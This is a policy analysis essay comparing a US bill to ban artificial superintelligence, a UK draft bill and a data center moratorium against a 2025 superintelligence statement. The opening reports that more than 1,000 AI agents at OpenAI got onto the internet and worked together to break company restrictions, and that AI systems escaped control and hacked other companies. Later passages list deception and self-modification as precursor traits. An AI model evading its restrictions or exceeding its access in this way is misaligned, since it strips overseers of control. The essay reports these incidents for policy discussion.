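### How the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. They were reacting largely to models that already exist. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. It describes one incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to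 break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The signatories of October 2025 were mostly worried about a system nobody had built yet, so it isn't surprising that the bill covers more than their statement did.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar released a summary on 3 September that covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

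The bill's newer definition is narrower than the summary's, because a system must outperform people, not just match them, and must do so in most domains. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president thought might qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks, and the summary's definition would have outlawed it at release. The bill's definition would have covered Astra only if it outperformed people in most domains.

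Even so, the bill's definition is looser than the statement's. The bill uses "most", the word in FLI's press release, while the signatories endorsed "essentially all". The bill also doesn't specify which humans count in "human cognitive performance". Under the statement, a system must outperform *all* humans, including the best specialist in every field. A court could read the bill as referring to an average adult, whom today's best models probably already beat at most desk work.

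Sanders himself seems to mean something stricter by "superintelligence". In a post that Axios quoted, he called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. If the bill used those words, it would be much closer to the statement.

The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet this definition without being generally intelligent. For example, a model that was brilliant at designing viruses and breaking into computers but poor at law, history and most other subjects might count as a superintelligence under the bill, but it would not under the statement.

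### The ban on precursors

Another part of the bill puts existing models at more risk by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, quotes the bill as defining a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them.

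The list starts with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it also includes hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the leading labs' current models. He cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

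A press release isn't law, and a company could argue that automating AI research means doing all of it without human researchers. It would have more trouble arguing that "greatly accelerate" doesn't apply. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. He allows that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but it would be odd if it didn't.

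Dean Ball objected to the statement on the grounds that a legal definition would cover systems people want. His objection applies much better to this bill. In one respect the bill is even stricter than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing models. The bill's word "possess" could make it a crime merely to have downloaded a model with one of the six traits.

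Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for violations, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right that many systems would stay legal. A system that reads X-rays, for example, has none of the reported traits. But a model that is good at designing drugs may also be good at designing toxins, so the rule on weapons could cover some medical AI.

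### The pause

The pause on advanced AI is separate from the permanent ban and would begin at once. According to Stan, it applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. GPT-4 took more than that in 2023, so the pause would stop companies from training anything on GPT-4's scale. That makes it closer to FLI's 2023 pause letter than to the 2025 statement.

The pause has no fixed length and would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could shorten it by speeding up this work or extend it for years by leaving posts empty.

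Afterwards, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing one to the public. This licensing regime is much like the one Max Tegmark defended against Ball, but it adds a permanent ban on superintelligence. The statement doesn't propose licensing for ordinary frontier models.

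The bill's ban is also permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but the bill describes no evidence that would justify repeal, whereas the statement sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition. Someone like Yoshua Bengio, who wrote of advancing safely toward superintelligence, could sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradiction.

### Objections to the bill, and its prospects

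The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, responded to the announcement before the full text was out. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He said more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He thinks safety research should continue alongside the development of more capable AI, and he warned that China would not stop just because the United States did.

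Castro blurs the difference between the permanent ban and the temporary pause when he calls the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances". Companies could still improve smaller models that lack the listed traits and, once the pause ended, train larger ones with approval. But he is right that the bill would temporarily stop progress at the frontier, where he expects many of the benefits.

His point about China is stronger. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would start whether or not either was in place. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an agreement. He said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the concern about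 China.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears disagree with their approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

The bill is very unlikely to become law in its present form. In an Associated Press report republished by Fortune as *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Joey Cappelletti wrote that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the bill doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

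Casar already seems to be planning a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill could be closer to the statement, which clearly covers automated research aimed at superintelligence. But its scope would depend on a definition of recursive self-improvement that doesn't exist yet. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

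### The UK bill

The British proposal resembles the statement more closely. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims:

- prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK
- monitor and restrict its precursors
- start the UK on leading negotiations for an international agreement

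Only the first of these is in the statement. The third is a natural addition. The second could extend the bill to other AI, and how far would depend on what counts as a precursor. A list like the Sanders–Casar one would cover models already on sale, while a rule against AI systems that design their own successors would cover far fewer.

The bill appears to define superintelligence by whether a system could make human authorities ineffective, rather than by how well it performs on cognitive tasks, as the statement does. The bill's definition better fits the fear of losing control, but it is harder to test because nobody can safely check whether a system could overpower a government. It could also leave out a superintelligence that excelled at everything but was securely contained, which the statement would still prohibit.

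The bill has little chance of passing because the government opposes it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Seventy is only about one in twenty members of the two houses.

The government has not settled on an alternative either. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that it was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Parliament as a whole is at an early stage. In mid-November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was still preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

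### The data center moratorium

Sanders had already used the statement to support a different demand in March 2026, when he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers. The bill's findings, which explain why Congress should act, quote the statement's demand in full, including both conditions. In the official outline, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the quotation comes right after a passage from the 2023 pause letter.

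The quotation is accurate, but the bill calls for a moratorium on new data centers, which the statement never mentions. Data centers can run chatbots, translate documents or help discover drugs, and the moratorium would limit all of these uses because they compete for the same computing power. A signatory who shares FLI's enthusiasm for AI tools could easily think the moratorium was a mistake. But it doesn't require anyone to stop using AI, and existing data centers could keep running.

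The moratorium would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. That could happen long before or long after the statement's conditions are met, depending on what Congress counts as protection. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day Sanders introduced it and had gone no further by June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the unofficial tracker Congress Docket.

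The findings name Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, but they show only that Sanders thought the scientists' warning helped his case. They don't show that either man supports the moratorium, though a reader who first meets the statement there could easily assume so. Politicians often cite scientists who warn about a danger without asking whether those scientists like the proposed remedy.

### Signatories and the later proposals

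It would be the same mistake to list Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak as backers of the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would prohibit superintelligence, and all three signed a call to do so, but their signatures alone don't show that they support the bill. Neither the announcement of 3 September nor Roll Call's report of the unveiling names any of the three as a supporter.

Cappelletti reported that multiple employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. He quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz said that a ban on superintelligence development would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like the statement's conditional ban than the bill's permanent one, so endorsing the bill may not mean supporting every clause.

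Attending the same event is even weaker evidence. Steve Bannon, who signed the statement, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September. That suggests the issue unites people who agree on little else, but it doesn't show whether Bannon wants a new federal department.

Some people have asked for more since 2025. Prince Harry, one of the statement's best-known signatories, called in September 2026 for a slowdown of AI development, which is broader than a ban on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may have wanted a slowdown all along and signed the narrower statement because it was the one available.

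In either case, Harry's view doesn't change what the statement calls for. Tens of thousands of people had endorsed its wording by the end of October 2025, and none of them agreed to whatever another signatory might say a year later. If Harry decided tomorrow that superintelligence was harmless, the statement would still call for a prohibition. His remarks are good evidence of what he wants now, but they are at most weak evidence of what he thought he was signing.

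Ball, one of the statement's main critics, signed a 2026 letter by employees of frontier AI labs about being able to pace AI development. His positions are compatible, since someone can want the ability to slow AI down and still think a ban on superintelligence would be a disaster. Signing the letter doesn't mean Ball secretly supported the statement, just as Harry's call for a slowdown doesn't mean the statement Harry signed asked for one.
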